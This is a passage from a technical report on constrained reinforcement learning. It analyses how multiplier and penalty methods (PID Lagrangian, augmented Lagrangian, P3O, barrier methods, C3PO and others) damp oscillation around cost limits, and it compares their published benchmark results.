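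Because λ* scales with the rewards, the three gains and the starting λ must scale with them too to produce the same training run. To avoid this, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, |∇J_R|/|∇J_C|. Reward and cost then have equal weight at λ = 1, whatever their units, which makes 1 a natural starting value. In their last experiment, they multiplied the rewards in PointGoal1 by 0.1, 1 and 10, with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. The three runs differed dramatically without the ratio but were nearly identical with it.

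In 2020 these results were the best on Safety Gym, though PID has not won every comparison since.

### A quadratic penalty as a damper

The augmented Lagrangian, a method from constrained optimisation that dates from 1969, also damps the multiplier. It keeps the multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty, ½κx², to the loss. The slope of the penalty is κx, so the total weight on cost is λ + κx. The PID rule without its derivative term gives the same weight when K_P = κ.

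In the derivation by Stooke and colleagues, the quadratic penalty adds κ∇x∇xᵀ to the friction, as a proportional gain would, but it also adds κx∇²x, where ∇²x is the curvature of the cost surface. This second term can reduce the friction, for instance when the cost is above the limit and the surface curves downwards. It vanishes at the limit, where x is zero.

The two methods differ less than they seem to, because λ in the PID version already includes K_P x, so the term λ∇²x in the friction matrix contains K_P x∇²x. If K_P = κ and the starting points match, the two methods follow the same path in continuous time. In practice, they differ in when they measure x. PID sets λ once per batch and holds it through all of PPO's passes over the data, whereas a quadratic penalty in the loss can weaken during those passes as the estimated cost of the new policy falls.

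Dai and colleagues added this idea to PPO in 2023 as augmented proximal policy optimization (APPO). As Belouadah and colleagues describe it, the weight on cost is max(0, λ + κx), so with λ = 1 and κ = 0.2 the weight becomes positive once the cost rises to within 5 of the limit. After the policy update, λ is set to max(0, λ + κx), so κ serves as both K_P and K_I. In the one-variable model, κ = 0.2 gives a damping ratio of only about 0.25, but the swings die out quickly because they last about 14 iterations each and are small, with a first overshoot of 1.6λ*.

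Belouadah and colleagues object to the shared coefficient, because a κ large enough to correct the policy firmly also makes λ grow aggressively, which can bring the oscillation back. (The settings they list for their own APPO runs include a separate learning rate for λ, so the version they tested may not have had this problem.)

A quadratic penalty also helps where the best policy is a mixture. In the earlier example with policies A and B, all mixtures of the two scored the same at λ = 0.2. With the penalty, a mixture with violation x scores 7 + (0.2 − λ)x − ½κx², which has a single peak at x = (0.2 − λ)/κ. At λ = 0.2, the half-and-half mixture scores highest. A small error in λ also no longer makes the learner jump from one policy to the other. For example, with κ = 0.01 and λ = 0.19, the best mixture has a violation of 1.

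This is roughly why the last policy, and not just the average of all policies, can converge. Lu and colleagues prove this convergence for a method with two nested loops. The inner loop holds λ fixed and improves the policy until it is nearly optimal for that λ, within a tolerance that shrinks like 1/t² in round t. The outer loop then updates λ. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², the final policy is within ε of the best return and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

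In this report's notation, their multiplier rule is λ ← λ + ½κ·max(x, −λ/κ). However far the cost is below the limit, λ falls by at most half in one round, so it never drops straight to zero. This avoids the restarts from λ = 0 that cause repeated overshoots.

The theorem assumes that the inner problem can be solved almost perfectly, which is hard because the effective reward changes as the policy changes. Lu and colleagues show how to do it in two cases. The first is a policy stored as a table of probabilities, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state. A robot that always starts at rest doesn't meet that condition. The second is a log-linear policy, which computes its probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. The features must be able to represent the required policies almost exactly. In both cases the number of gradient evaluations grows like 1/ε⁶,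 so halving the tolerance ε takes 64 times as many evaluations.

The proof does not cover neural networks. On Safety-Gymnasium's robot tasks, Lu and colleagues describe their method as comparable to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The theorem allows any positive κ, but they warn that a very large κ makes the inner problem ill-conditioned. The loss is then so steep across the limit that the optimizer must take tiny steps, which make little progress along the limit.

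Some methods set a limit in every state, not only on the average, so they need a multiplier λ for each state, which a second neural network predicts. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes oscillation worse. When the network raises λ near a hazard, it may also raise it in safe places nearby, and when the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, the network may lose the penalty it had learned there. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty, which takes effect immediately, before the network has adjusted λ. They also train the network to match a computed target for each state instead of updating its parameters along the gradient, because the network's shape distorts the size of gradient updates. In their experiments, APPO's penalty alone did little to stabilize a multiplier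 network and often reduced return.

### Allowing for a steep cost surface

A quadratic penalty with a fixed κ overshoots where the cost surface is steep. CSPO, which Belouadah and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the weight λ on cost with an effective multiplier:

λ + αw·max(0, x), where w = 1/|∇x|².

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation x that one correction should remove. If the cost surface is close to a plane, the shortest step that removes this fraction is −αx∇x/|∇x|². The added weight produces this step when it multiplies the cost gradient ∇x.

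For a violation of 5 and α = 0.3, the correction should lower the cost by 1.5. The added weight is 0.015 where the steepness |∇x| is 10 and 0.0006 where it is 50, so a full step lowers the cost by 1.5 in both cases. A quadratic penalty with κ = 0.003 would also lower the cost by 1.5 at a steepness of 10, but at 50 it would lower the cost by 37.5, to far below the limit.

In the one-variable model, a grows with the square of the steepness and w shrinks by the same factor, so CSPO adds the same friction everywhere. The gradient ratio from the PID experiments makes the length of the cost step independent of steepness, but not the change in cost. CSPO doesn't rescale λ itself, so the slow swings still get faster on a steep surface.

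The added weight is zero at and below the limit, so it does not change the solution. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the original and modified problems have the same candidate optima. Their method needs one extra gradient calculation per iteration. Because gradient estimates are noisy, it also clips w, smooths it with a moving average and keeps it fixed during each policy update.

They measured how many epochs (here, iterations of 20,000 steps) a run needed to get back under the limit after breaking it. CSPO was the fastest of six methods on six of nine tasks and APPO on the other three. Four of the methods compare as follows on four of the tasks:

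| Task | CSPO | APPO | PID | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 |

Both methods with a quadratic penalty recover quickly, which fits the idea that responding immediately to violations matters most. The evidence for the steepness scaling is weaker. APPO is the method most similar to CSPO that lacks this scaling, but its penalty also takes effect before the limit is reached, so the comparison changes two things at once. Belouadah and colleagues also chose α separately for the two kinds of task, using 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion.

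Policies took longer to recover where the cost surface was steep than where it was flat (6.2 epochs against 2.3 for Humanoid, and 5.3 against 3.6 for Ant). The CSPO paper attributes this to deliberate caution. It may also be a side effect of the update rule, because an update that increases reward raises the cost more where the surface is steep, while CSPO's correction stays the same size.

For tasks where the size of the violations is hard to predict, they suggest letting α grow with the violation by setting α = x/d, clipped to between 0 and 1, where x is the violation and d is the limit. With a limit of 25, a violation of 5 gives α = 0.2 and a violation of 25 or more gives α = 1. The correction then grows with the square of the violation, so it is very small near the limit and barely damps small oscillations. In their tests, this version kept to the limit about as well as a tuned fixed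 α but did not consistently achieve a higher return.

### Estimating the disturbance

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues used active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to set the multiplier λ. Much of what moves the cost is unknown, because the policy changes, λ* drifts and the measurements are noisy. ADRC treats all the unknown influences as one disturbance, the part of the change in the cost's speed that is not due to λ. An observer keeps a running estimate that follows this disturbance at a rate ω_o, and the controller sets λ to cancel it.

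The other part is a smooth reference path, so that λ does not have to close a large initial gap at once. ADRC steers the cost along a curve r(t) that starts at the current cost and slope and approaches the limit d without overshooting. The parameter c_r sets the speed. If the cost starts at 65 with zero slope, the limit is 25 and c_r = 0.1, the target is about 54 after 10 iterations, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50.

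Written out, the rule for λ is

λ = (k_p + ω_o k_d)(J_C − r) + (k_d + ω_o)(J_C − r)′ + ω_o k_p ∫(J_C − r) dt − r″,

with two tuning parameters, k_p and k_d. The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral control of the distance to the path. With a constant ω_o and r = d, this is simply a PID multiplier, as Zhang and colleagues prove. The observer therefore adds no new kind of response. What ADRC does add is the moving target and a rule that recomputes ω_o during training.

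They tested it against an ordinary multiplier and a PID multiplier, with five random seeds each. With PPO on four of the tasks, the share of training episodes over the limit and the average training cost were:

| Task | Ordinary | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90%, cost 84 | 85%, cost 69 | 50%, cost 34 |
| CarCircle | 47%, cost 34 | 53%, cost 31 | 21%, cost 19 |
| RacecarGoal | 81%, cost 54 | 72%, cost 49 | 47%, cost 30 |
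| RacecarPush | 58%, cost 36 | 71%, cost 50 | 47%, cost 29 |

The limit was 25, so even with ADRC the average stayed above it on three of the four. Across all their tests, Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer violations, up to 89% smaller violations and up to 67% lower average cost.

These effects are large, but they don't measure damping alone. Even a steady policy with an expected cost of 25 will exceed 25 in many single episodes, so a method can lower its violation rate just by keeping its average cost further below the limit. ADRC seems to have done that on the Hopper speed-limit task. With PPO, its average cost was 17.4 against 23.9 for PID, which left nearly a third of the allowance unused, and its average reward was 15% lower. With TRPO, an older relative of PPO, its cost was 12.0 against 24.4, which left about half the allowance unused, and its reward was 25% lower.

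The ablation, which removed one part of ADRC at a time, suggests that the path and the varying ω_o both help on some tasks. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the full method was over the limit in 33% of episodes and PID in 79%. Removing the path or fixing ω_o raised ADRC's rate to 54% or 65%, but the main text and the appendix disagree about which change produced which rate. On CarButton with PPO, by the appendix's labels, removing the path made no real difference, with 93% of episodes over the limit without it and 94% with it.

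The remaining parameters still matter when ω_o is chosen automatically, although Zhang and colleagues present the automatic choice as an end to hand-tuning. With PPO on CarPush, where a wheeled robot pushes a box, 16% of episodes exceeded the limit at k_p = 0.1 and 86% at k_p = 1, compared with 46% for the ordinary multiplier. The rule for choosing ω_o is also sensitive to noise. It estimates how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost by dividing changes in the cost's acceleration by changes in the cost and taking the largest ratio. When two successive cost measurements are almost equal, noise alone can make that ratio huge.

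### Choosing the gains

The one-variable model gives a starting value for K_P that requires nothing but a log. Run the ordinary multiplier first and count the iterations in a full swing, P. Then set

K_P ≈ K_I · P/π.

With K_I = 0.01 and swings of 63 iterations, the rule gives 0.2, close to the exact value of 0.18. It follows from the oscillator because the length of a swing depends on how strongly the cost responds to λ, which also determines how much friction is needed. The rule applies as written when the code adds K_I x to λ directly. If the code updates λ with Adam, the effective K_I replaces K_I in the rule.

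Noise makes this harder. With K_P = 0.18 and a standard error of 5.5, measurement error alone shakes λ by about 1 in either direction at every iteration, which is as much as λ* itself if λ* = 1. Smoothing the violation before it enters the proportional term reduces the shaking, but it also makes the response late, and a late response damps less. In the model, the trade-off looks like this:

| Weight on the old average | Average age of the data, in iterations | Shaking of λ | Damping ratio |
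|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Stooke and colleagues used 0.95, which does little harm when a swing lasts several hundred iterations but removes nearly all the benefit of K_P when it lasts 63. Zhang and colleagues also used 0.95 in their ADRC experiments, with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01 for the PID baseline on every task, so the PID multiplier that ADRC outperformed may not have been damping much. As a rule of thumb, the average age of the data should stay well below P/6.

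If K_P is too high, the policy reacts to measurement noise. In the model without smoothing, measurement error makes the true cost vary with a standard deviation of 2.7 at K_P = 0, 1.9 at K_P = 0.18 and 5.6 at K_P = 1. Just below K_P = 2, each correction is about twice as large as the violation, so the cost jumps from one side of the limit to the other at every update. If λ reaches the policy one iteration late, this instability starts at about half that gain. It looks quite different in a log from the slow swings that K_P is meant to damp, and the remedy is to lower K_P instead of raising it.

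Once K_P damps the oscillation, K_I can be increased to shorten the initial period of violation. Quadrupling K_I cuts the total violation before λ reaches λ* by three quarters, but K_P must then about double to keep the damping ratio at 1. Doubling K_P also doubles the noise in λ, so larger batches may be necessary first.

K_D can stay at zero unless the first overshoot is the main concern. The difference between two batches' cost estimates is noisier than either estimate, and the derivative term counts only increases, so the errors don't cancel. If the true cost were constant and each estimate had a standard error of 5.5, the derivative term at K_D = 3 would add about 9 to λ on average. Stooke and colleagues avoided most of this by smoothing the cost and comparing it with its value 15 iterations earlier.

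Another option is to adjust the policy's learning rate. According to Belouadah and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 by combining PID feedback with a policy learning rate that depends on λ, which adds more settings to tune. Reducing the step size when λ is large has much the same effect as dividing by 1 + λ. In the model with an ordinary multiplier, however, slowing the policy makes the slow swings worse. Cutting its learning rate to a quarter doubles the length of a swing and halves the damping ratio, from 0.1 to 0.05, because the policy takes even longer to respond to λ. If only one of the two can be slowed, it should be the multiplier.

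## Choosing a penalty function that starts at the limit or before it

A penalty method drops the learned multiplier and lets the slope of a fixed penalty, κφ′(x), set the weight on cost. The curvature of the penalty, κφ″(x), then does the work of K_P. In the one-variable model,

x′ = a(λ* − κφ′(x)) − bx.

The cost settles where the right-hand side is zero, which is close to the point where the penalty's slope equals λ*. Near that point, a small deviation shrinks at the rate b + aκφ″. This is the same as the friction of the PID multiplier, with the curvature φ″ in place of K_P. With a = 1, b = 0.02 and a curvature of 0.2, a deviation halves in about three iterations, whereas the ordinary multiplier's swings took 69 to halve.

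Too much curvature has the same drawbacks as too high a K_P. It passes measurement error on to the policy, and in the model the swings grow once b + aκφ″ exceeds 2. The penalty also keeps no running sum of violations, so if its slope reaches λ* at the wrong cost, the policy stays at that cost for the rest of training.

### Penalties that start at the limit

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced P3O, which adds κ·max(0, x) to PPO's loss. Below the limit the penalty is zero and training is ordinary PPO. Above it the slope is κ, however large the violation. For x, P3O uses a prediction of the new policy's violation, made from the old policy's data:

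(1 − γ)(J_C − d) + average of max( w·A_C, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_C ).

Here J_C is the cost of the old policy, A_C is the cost advantage and w is PPO's probability ratio. The max mirrors PPO's min, so the update gains nothing from making a costly action more than 20% less likely. The factor 1 − γ puts the measured violation on the same scale as the average advantages, so κ and λ* have the same units. Since the prediction changes during PPO's passes over the data, the penalty can switch off partway through an update.

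A penalty is *exact* if, for some finite κ, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. P3O's penalty is exact when κ is larger than λ*, and the proof is short. Take any policy π with violation x, and let π* be the best policy within the limit. Then

J_R(π) − κ·max(0, x) ≤ J_R(π) − λ*·max(0, x) ≤ J_R(π) − λ*x ≤ J_R(π*).

The first step holds because κ is at least λ*, and the second because max(0, x) is never smaller than x. The third holds because π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, where its constraint term is zero (either its cost is exactly d or λ* is zero). π* incurs no penalty, so no policy can score higher.

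The third step requires the problem to be concave. A constrained Markov decision process is concave when a policy is described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, but not when the policy is described by the parameters of a neural network. For a real robot, the theorem therefore gives only a rough idea of how large κ has to be and guarantees little.

The earlier example with policies A and B, where λ* is 0.2, illustrates the theorem. With κ = 0.3, policy A scores 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 5.5, policy B scores 4 and the half-and-half mixture scores 7. The mixture alone now scores highest, which no fixed multiplier could achieve. With κ = 0.2, however, A also scores 7, although its cost is 40. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for κ ≥ λ*, but it holds in this example only when κ > λ*. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) uses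 this stricter condition in its general proof.

The penalty is exact because of its kink at the limit, where the slope jumps from 0 to κ and so passes any λ* below κ. But this jump is infinite curvature at a single point, which causes the sawtooth described earlier and amplifies measurement error.

With noisy batches the penalty is no longer exact. If each batch sets the pull for one whole update, the penalty must be on in a share λ*/κ of the batches to balance λ*. With λ* = 1, a standard error of 5.5 and no bend in the frontier, this gives:

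| κ | Share of batches with the penalty on | Where the true cost settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 4.6 above the limit |
| 2 | 50% | on the limit |
| 5 | 20% | 4.6 below the limit |
| 20 | 5% | at least 9 below the limit |

Choosing κ again means guessing λ*, but the guess can be rough, since increasing κ tenfold from 2 to 20 changes the cost by about 9. Larger batches reduce all of these distances.

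Zhang and colleagues give another reason not to choose a very large κ. P3O estimates the new policy's results using states that the old policy visited. They prove that the worst-case error from this grows like κm√δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the KL divergence between the two policies. Doubling κ therefore doubles the worst-case error unless the divergence falls to a quarter. In practice, they either standardise the advantages so that one κ works across tasks, or raise κ step by step up to a cap.

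In tests with five runs per method, P3O ended close to the limit. On AntCircle, where a four-legged robot earns reward for moving in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower region, P3O had a return of 254 at a cost of 46, with a limit of 50. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 190 at a cost of 28, and its learning curves fluctuated the most of the methods tested. Some of the 34% difference in return is probably due to PPO-Lagrangian staying so far below the limit, which better multiplier settings might have corrected. P3O also recovered from starting outside a limit. In a navigation task with one limit for hazards and another for pillars, the untrained robot broke the hazard limit but rarely reached a pillar. Pillars became a problem too as the robot got faster, but P3O still finished within both limits.

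A quadratic penalty, ½κ·max(0, x)², has no kink, but its slope is zero at the limit. Like a proportional term (K_P) without an integral term (K_I), it therefore lets the cost settle above the limit, by about λ* in the model even with κ = 1. This excess reaches zero only as κ grows without bound, and the curvature makes the cost jump back and forth well before then. The augmented Lagrangian avoids this by keeping a multiplier alongside its quadratic term.

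Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, combine the linear and quadratic shapes. They object that P3O's constant slope is too weak to bring a policy back quickly from a severe violation, and that the kink makes the gradient inaccurate at the limit. Their method, EPO, uses the penalty

κ( αx + (1 − α)x² ) for x > 0,

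with the violation scaled by its typical size in the current data. The weight α is 1 for a scaled violation up to ½, 0.5 between ½ and 1, and 0 above 1. The slope is therefore κ for small violations, rises to 1.5κ at a violation of 1, and is 2κx beyond that. A violation of 2 gets four times the pull of a small one. Two critics, one trained on the violation and the other on its square, supply the estimates for the two terms, and Gao and colleagues call the pair with its weighting a penalty metric network. The rule for α is a fixed set of thresholds, so the network learns to predict costs but doesn't learn the shape of the penalty.

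The penalty is linear near the limit so that it can be exact with a finite κ. Gao and colleagues prove that with α = 1 a finite κ above λ* is enough, while the quadratic part would need κ to grow forever. To remove the kink, their practical version replaces max(0, x) with the softplus function log(1 + eˣ), whose slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is ½ at x = 0. Noise smooths P3O's penalty in the same way, though unintentionally. With softplus, the cost settles on the limit if κ = 2λ* and below it if κ is larger. EPO's penalty therefore acts on the policy before any violation, although the method's name describes an exterior penalty.

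How the code scales x determines how far below the limit the penalty starts to take effect. If a violation of 1 enters the softplus as 0.01, as it would with P3O's factor of 1 − γ, the slope is still 44% of its maximum when the cost is 25 below the limit. The penalty is then almost a fixed multiplier, with little curvature to damp the oscillation.

### When the coefficient is too low or too high

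A linear penalty with κ below λ* is too weak to offset the reward for exceeding the limit, so the cost rises until the bend in the frontier stops it. In the model, with λ* = 1 and κ = 0.8, the cost settles 10 above the limit. A κ that is too high lowers the return instead.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, ran both cases with soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy method. In one task a simulated vehicle had to follow a wavy path that went 2.5 metres to either side, in a lane that ended at 1.8 metres. In the other a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top lay above a ceiling. They trained ten policies per setting and tested each for 1,000 episodes:

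| Task | Fixed penalty | Episodes without a violation | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | low | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | high | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Quadrotor | low | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor | high | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

The vehicle's error doubled with the high penalty. Part of that was unavoidable, since the path itself left the lane, but most of it wasn't. Yun and colleagues' own method, which uses a model of the motion to correct unsafe actions, had no violations on either task and errors of 0.53 and 0.59 metres. The quadrotor runs with the low penalty also varied a lot. The 95% interval for the typical run's share of safe episodes went from 7% to 90%, so a single successful run says little about whether a coefficient is large enough. (The limits here apply at every moment and not to an average, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a cost limit of 25.)

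A method can also have too low a coefficient by design. P2BPO, which Dey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is P3O with a softplus in place of the max. When Milosevic and colleagues ran it on CarButton with a limit of 25, it finished at a cost of 125. They suspect this happened because the algorithm has no penalty coefficient to increase.

### A barrier inside the limit

The other way to avoid a kink is to start the penalty before the limit and let its slope reach λ* while there is still a margin. *IPO* (Yongshuai Liu, Jiaxin Ding and Xin Liu, 2019) does this with a logarithmic barrier, a standard tool of constrained optimisation. It adds log(−x)/t to PPO's clipped objective, which is the same as adding −log(−x)/t to the loss. The constant t has the same role as 1/κ. As t increases, the barrier gets closer to an ideal penalty that is zero inside the limit and infinite outside it.

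Write m for the margin, −x. The slope of the barrier is 1/(tm), so the cost settles where

m = 1/(tλ*).

The curvature there is 1/(tm²), which equals λ*/m, so a logarithmic barrier can't combine a small margin with gentle curvature. With λ* = 1, a margin of 5 gives a curvature of 0.2, about the value of K_P that damped the multiplier well, while a margin of 0.5 gives a curvature of 2, where the swings start to grow. The margin lowers the objective by at most 1/t, because the frontier's slope is at most 1/(tm) over the distance m between the settling point and the limit.

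The units in this formula are easy to get wrong. PPO's clipped objective is an average advantage per step, roughly 1 − γ times the change in return, while the cost inside the logarithm is not scaled down. With γ = 0.99, a λ* of 1 unit of return per unit of cost counts as 0.01 in that objective. With t = 20, one of the two values the IPO paper plots, the margin is then 5 rather than 0.05. OmniSafe's *Penalty Function Algorithms* documents a version that computes the barrier's slope once per batch and uses it as a weight on cost, κ/(d − J_C + ε), where the small number ε prevents division by zero. If reward and cost advantages are on the same scale in that version, κ = 1/20 gives a margin of 0.05. Copying the constant from one codebase to the other would change the margin a hundredfold, and standardising the advantages would change it again.

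The best-known weakness of IPO is that log(−x) is undefined once the cost reaches the limit. The first policy must therefore already satisfy the constraint, as Zhang et al., Gao et al. and Belouadah et al. point out. Even after a feasible start, noise can push the measured cost over the limit. If the true cost stays 5 below the limit and the standard error is 5.5, this happens in about 18% of batches. OmniSafe's formula then gives a negative weight, so code that uses it needs a rule for this case, such as replacing negative weights with a large positive one.

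### Proactive CPO

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, continue the barrier past the limit as a straight line. The paper later appeared in the AAAI proceedings (2026). Its penalty, which comes from work on constrained training of neural networks, is

−(1/τ)·log(−x) for x ≤ −1/τ²,

τx − (1/τ)·log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise.

The first line is IPO's barrier with τ in place of t. Its slope, 1/(τm), rises to τ as the margin m shrinks to 1/τ², which is 0.0025 inside the limit with the default τ = 20. The slope stays at τ for smaller margins and above the limit. The penalty is therefore defined everywhere, so training can start from an unsafe policy. Far above the limit, it behaves like P3O's penalty with κ = τ.

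As long as λ* is below τ, the cost settles at the same margin as with IPO, 1/(τλ*). Yang and colleagues also measure the reward as an average advantage per step and the cost at full size. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 20, the margin is therefore about 5/λ* if λ* is in units of return per unit of cost.

They start the penalty early because, they argue, a Lagrangian method has no penalty until the cost exceeds the limit. This is true when the multiplier has fallen to zero. A multiplier near λ* penalizes cost on both sides of the limit, but that penalty has no curvature.

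The second part of Proactive CPO is an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the algorithm adds to the task's own reward. The bonus for each recorded action is the product of two factors. The first is a gate, a sigmoid function of the distance to the limit, which rises as the policy approaches the limit. With the default steepness of 0.3, the gate is 0.5 at a chosen distance δ inside the limit, 0.18 when the cost is 5 lower than that, and 0.05 when it is 10 lower. The second factor grows with the size of the action's cost advantage divided by the margin, so the actions that affect the cost most get the largest bonus. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the cost advantage, it would also reward actions that raise the cost. Yang and colleagues add in the text that the bonus applies only when the policy moves towards lower cost, and an implementation needs that condition. IP3O also gives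 an incentive inside the limit, but its incentive is smooth and has no separate gate.

Yang and colleagues bound the duality gap, the difference between the value of their penalised problem and the best return within the limit. For m constraints it is at most

m/τ + η·(sum of the largest possible intrinsic rewards),

where η is the weight of the bonus. The first term is the price of the barrier and shrinks as τ grows. The second doesn't. They set η to ω times the largest objective value divided by the largest bonus, so with one constraint the second term is about ω times the largest objective value. With ω = 0.01 the bonus alone could account for a gap of 1% at any τ.

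According to a further proposition, Proactive CPO's total violation stays below that of Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without bound. The proof doesn't support this, because it compares worst-case guarantees for the improvement per update, and a method with a better guarantee doesn't necessarily have a lower actual cost.

The experiments are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained four walking or hopping robots with a speed limit, and two robots that drive in circles without crossing a boundary. For the speed tasks they set the cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained policy, which avoids the extreme limits that can hide oscillation. The results below are averages over six runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the cost:

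| Task and limit | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost | Proactive CPO: return | Proactive CPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,307 | 260 ± 40 | 1,342 | 240 ± 3 |
| Walker2d, 333 | 2,785 | 296 ± 61 | 3,573 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,444 | 467 ± 110 | 3,752 | 448 ± 9 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,303 | 515 ± 294 | 3,747 | 432 ± 16 |
| PointCircle, 100 | 48.3 | 102 ± 20 | 49.5 | 89 ± 4 |
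| CarCircle, 100 | 19.0 | 108 ± 10 | 20.1 | 89 ± 2 |

Proactive CPO had the higher return and stayed under the limit on all six tasks. EPO also stayed under the limit on all six, but its return was lower than that of both methods in the table.

The narrow intervals show that separate runs of Proactive CPO finished at nearly the same cost. The evidence for steadiness within a run is Yang and colleagues' learning curves, which plot the mean of the last 100 episodes. Each batch holds about 10 episodes, so each point averages about ten updates and would hide a sawtooth lasting only a few. Slow swings would survive that smoothing, but the curves also average over six runs, which could hide them. The comparison also lacks a PID multiplier, and its Lagrangian baseline caps λ at 2. It is therefore good evidence that a barrier can beat an undamped multiplier, but it doesn't test a damped one.

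The margins of 10 to 20 in the table match 5/λ* if λ* lies between about 0.25 and 0.5, though measurement noise and the bonus may also contribute. When Yang and colleagues tried four values of τ, a larger τ raised both return and cost, as the formula predicts. Much of the margin disappeared when they tested trained policies on ten new random seeds, so a margin during training does not guarantee one after deployment. The average costs in that test were 252.5 for Hopper (limit 250), 465.9 for Ant (limit 465), 331.7 for Walker2d (limit 333) and 443.4 for HalfCheetah (limit 450).

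They also compared the barrier with two other shapes and found the logarithmic one the most stable on all four speed tasks. The quadratic alternative was τx² with τ = 1, without a max, so it also penalised the policy for being safer than the limit and pushed the cost up towards it. The exponential one was e^(τx) with τ = 0.01, whose slope changes by only 10% when the cost changes by 10. A one-sided quadratic or a steeper exponential would have tested the logarithmic shape better. They left out an inverse barrier because it did so poorly. They also plot runs without the intrinsic reward but give no numbers for the difference, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from that reward.

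### A penalty that recedes as the policy approaches

A fixed barrier always leaves a margin between the policy and the limit. Milosevic and colleagues wanted to remove that margin without letting the policy reach the limit early in training. They argue that a policy that gets there too soon can become stuck in a poor local optimum along the limit. A better route would follow the *central path*, the line of solutions that a barrier method passes through as its barrier weakens.

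Their earlier method, C-TRPO, does this by changing how it measures the distance between policies. TRPO limits the KL divergence of each update. C-TRPO limits the KL divergence plus β times a barrier term, where β sets how cautious the method is. If an update would use up a share u of the remaining margin, the barrier term is

−u − log(1 − u).

C-TRPO's barrier term is 0.19 when an update uses half the remaining margin below the limit, 1.40 when it uses 90%, and infinite when it uses all of it. The term depends only on this share, so the barrier moves outward as the policy approaches the limit, and in theory no permanent margin remains. Once the cost exceeds the limit, the term is undefined, and C-TRPO ignores reward and reduces the cost until the policy is safe again.

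C3PO, which Milosevic and colleagues presented in 2025, gets a similar effect with PPO and a one-sided linear penalty. Let b = d − J_C be the margin of the current policy and ΔC the predicted rise in cost. The penalty is

κ·max(0, ΔC − min(b, wb)), with 0 < w < 1.

Inside the limit, min(b, wb) is wb, so the penalty starts once an update uses more than a share w of the margin. With the paper's w of 0.05 and a margin of 20, the next update can raise the cost by 1 without penalty, and this allowance shrinks with the margin. If each update uses its full allowance, the margin halves in about 14 updates and falls to a tenth in about 45. The cost therefore rises more slowly as it nears the limit, whereas with the ordinary multiplier it reaches the limit at full speed before the first overshoot.

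When the cost is above the limit, b is negative, so min(b, wb) = b and the penalty equals P3O's. With w = 1, the two penalties are equal everywhere. For updates that raise the cost, the penalty corresponds exactly to C-TRPO's barrier, because capping the barrier term at some value is the same as capping the share u. Setting w = 0.05 corresponds to capping the barrier term at about 0.0013. The exactness proof for P3O then applies to each update separately, with the moving threshold in place of the limit.

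Noisy cost estimates restore some of the margin below the limit. Overestimating the margin does little harm, since the update may use only 5% of it, but a batch whose measured cost exceeds the limit triggers the full P3O penalty. If each such batch lowers the cost by the measured violation, a standard error of 5.5 leaves the true cost about 6 below the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues trained each method five times on eight tasks, for 10 million steps with a limit of 25. Each entry gives the average return, with the cost in brackets:

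| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (15) | 3,019 (13) | 3,122 (21) | 3,210 (29) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 (13) | 2,841 (12) | 3,020 (27) | 3,033 (23) |
| Humanoid | 5,389 (1) | 5,746 (12) | 5,492 (4) | 5,814 (13) |
| Hopper | 1,674 (10) | 1,621 (18) | 1,633 (15) | 240 (39) |
| CarButton | 2.3 (53) | 1.1 (34) | 0.2 (41) | 0.3 (39) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (38) | 19.3 (23) | 5.7 (17) | 9.4 (23) |
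| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5) | 29.5 (20) | 0.9 (13) | 30.9 (32) |
| PointPush | 4.5 (20) | 1.0 (25) | 0.7 (14) | 0.6 (18) |

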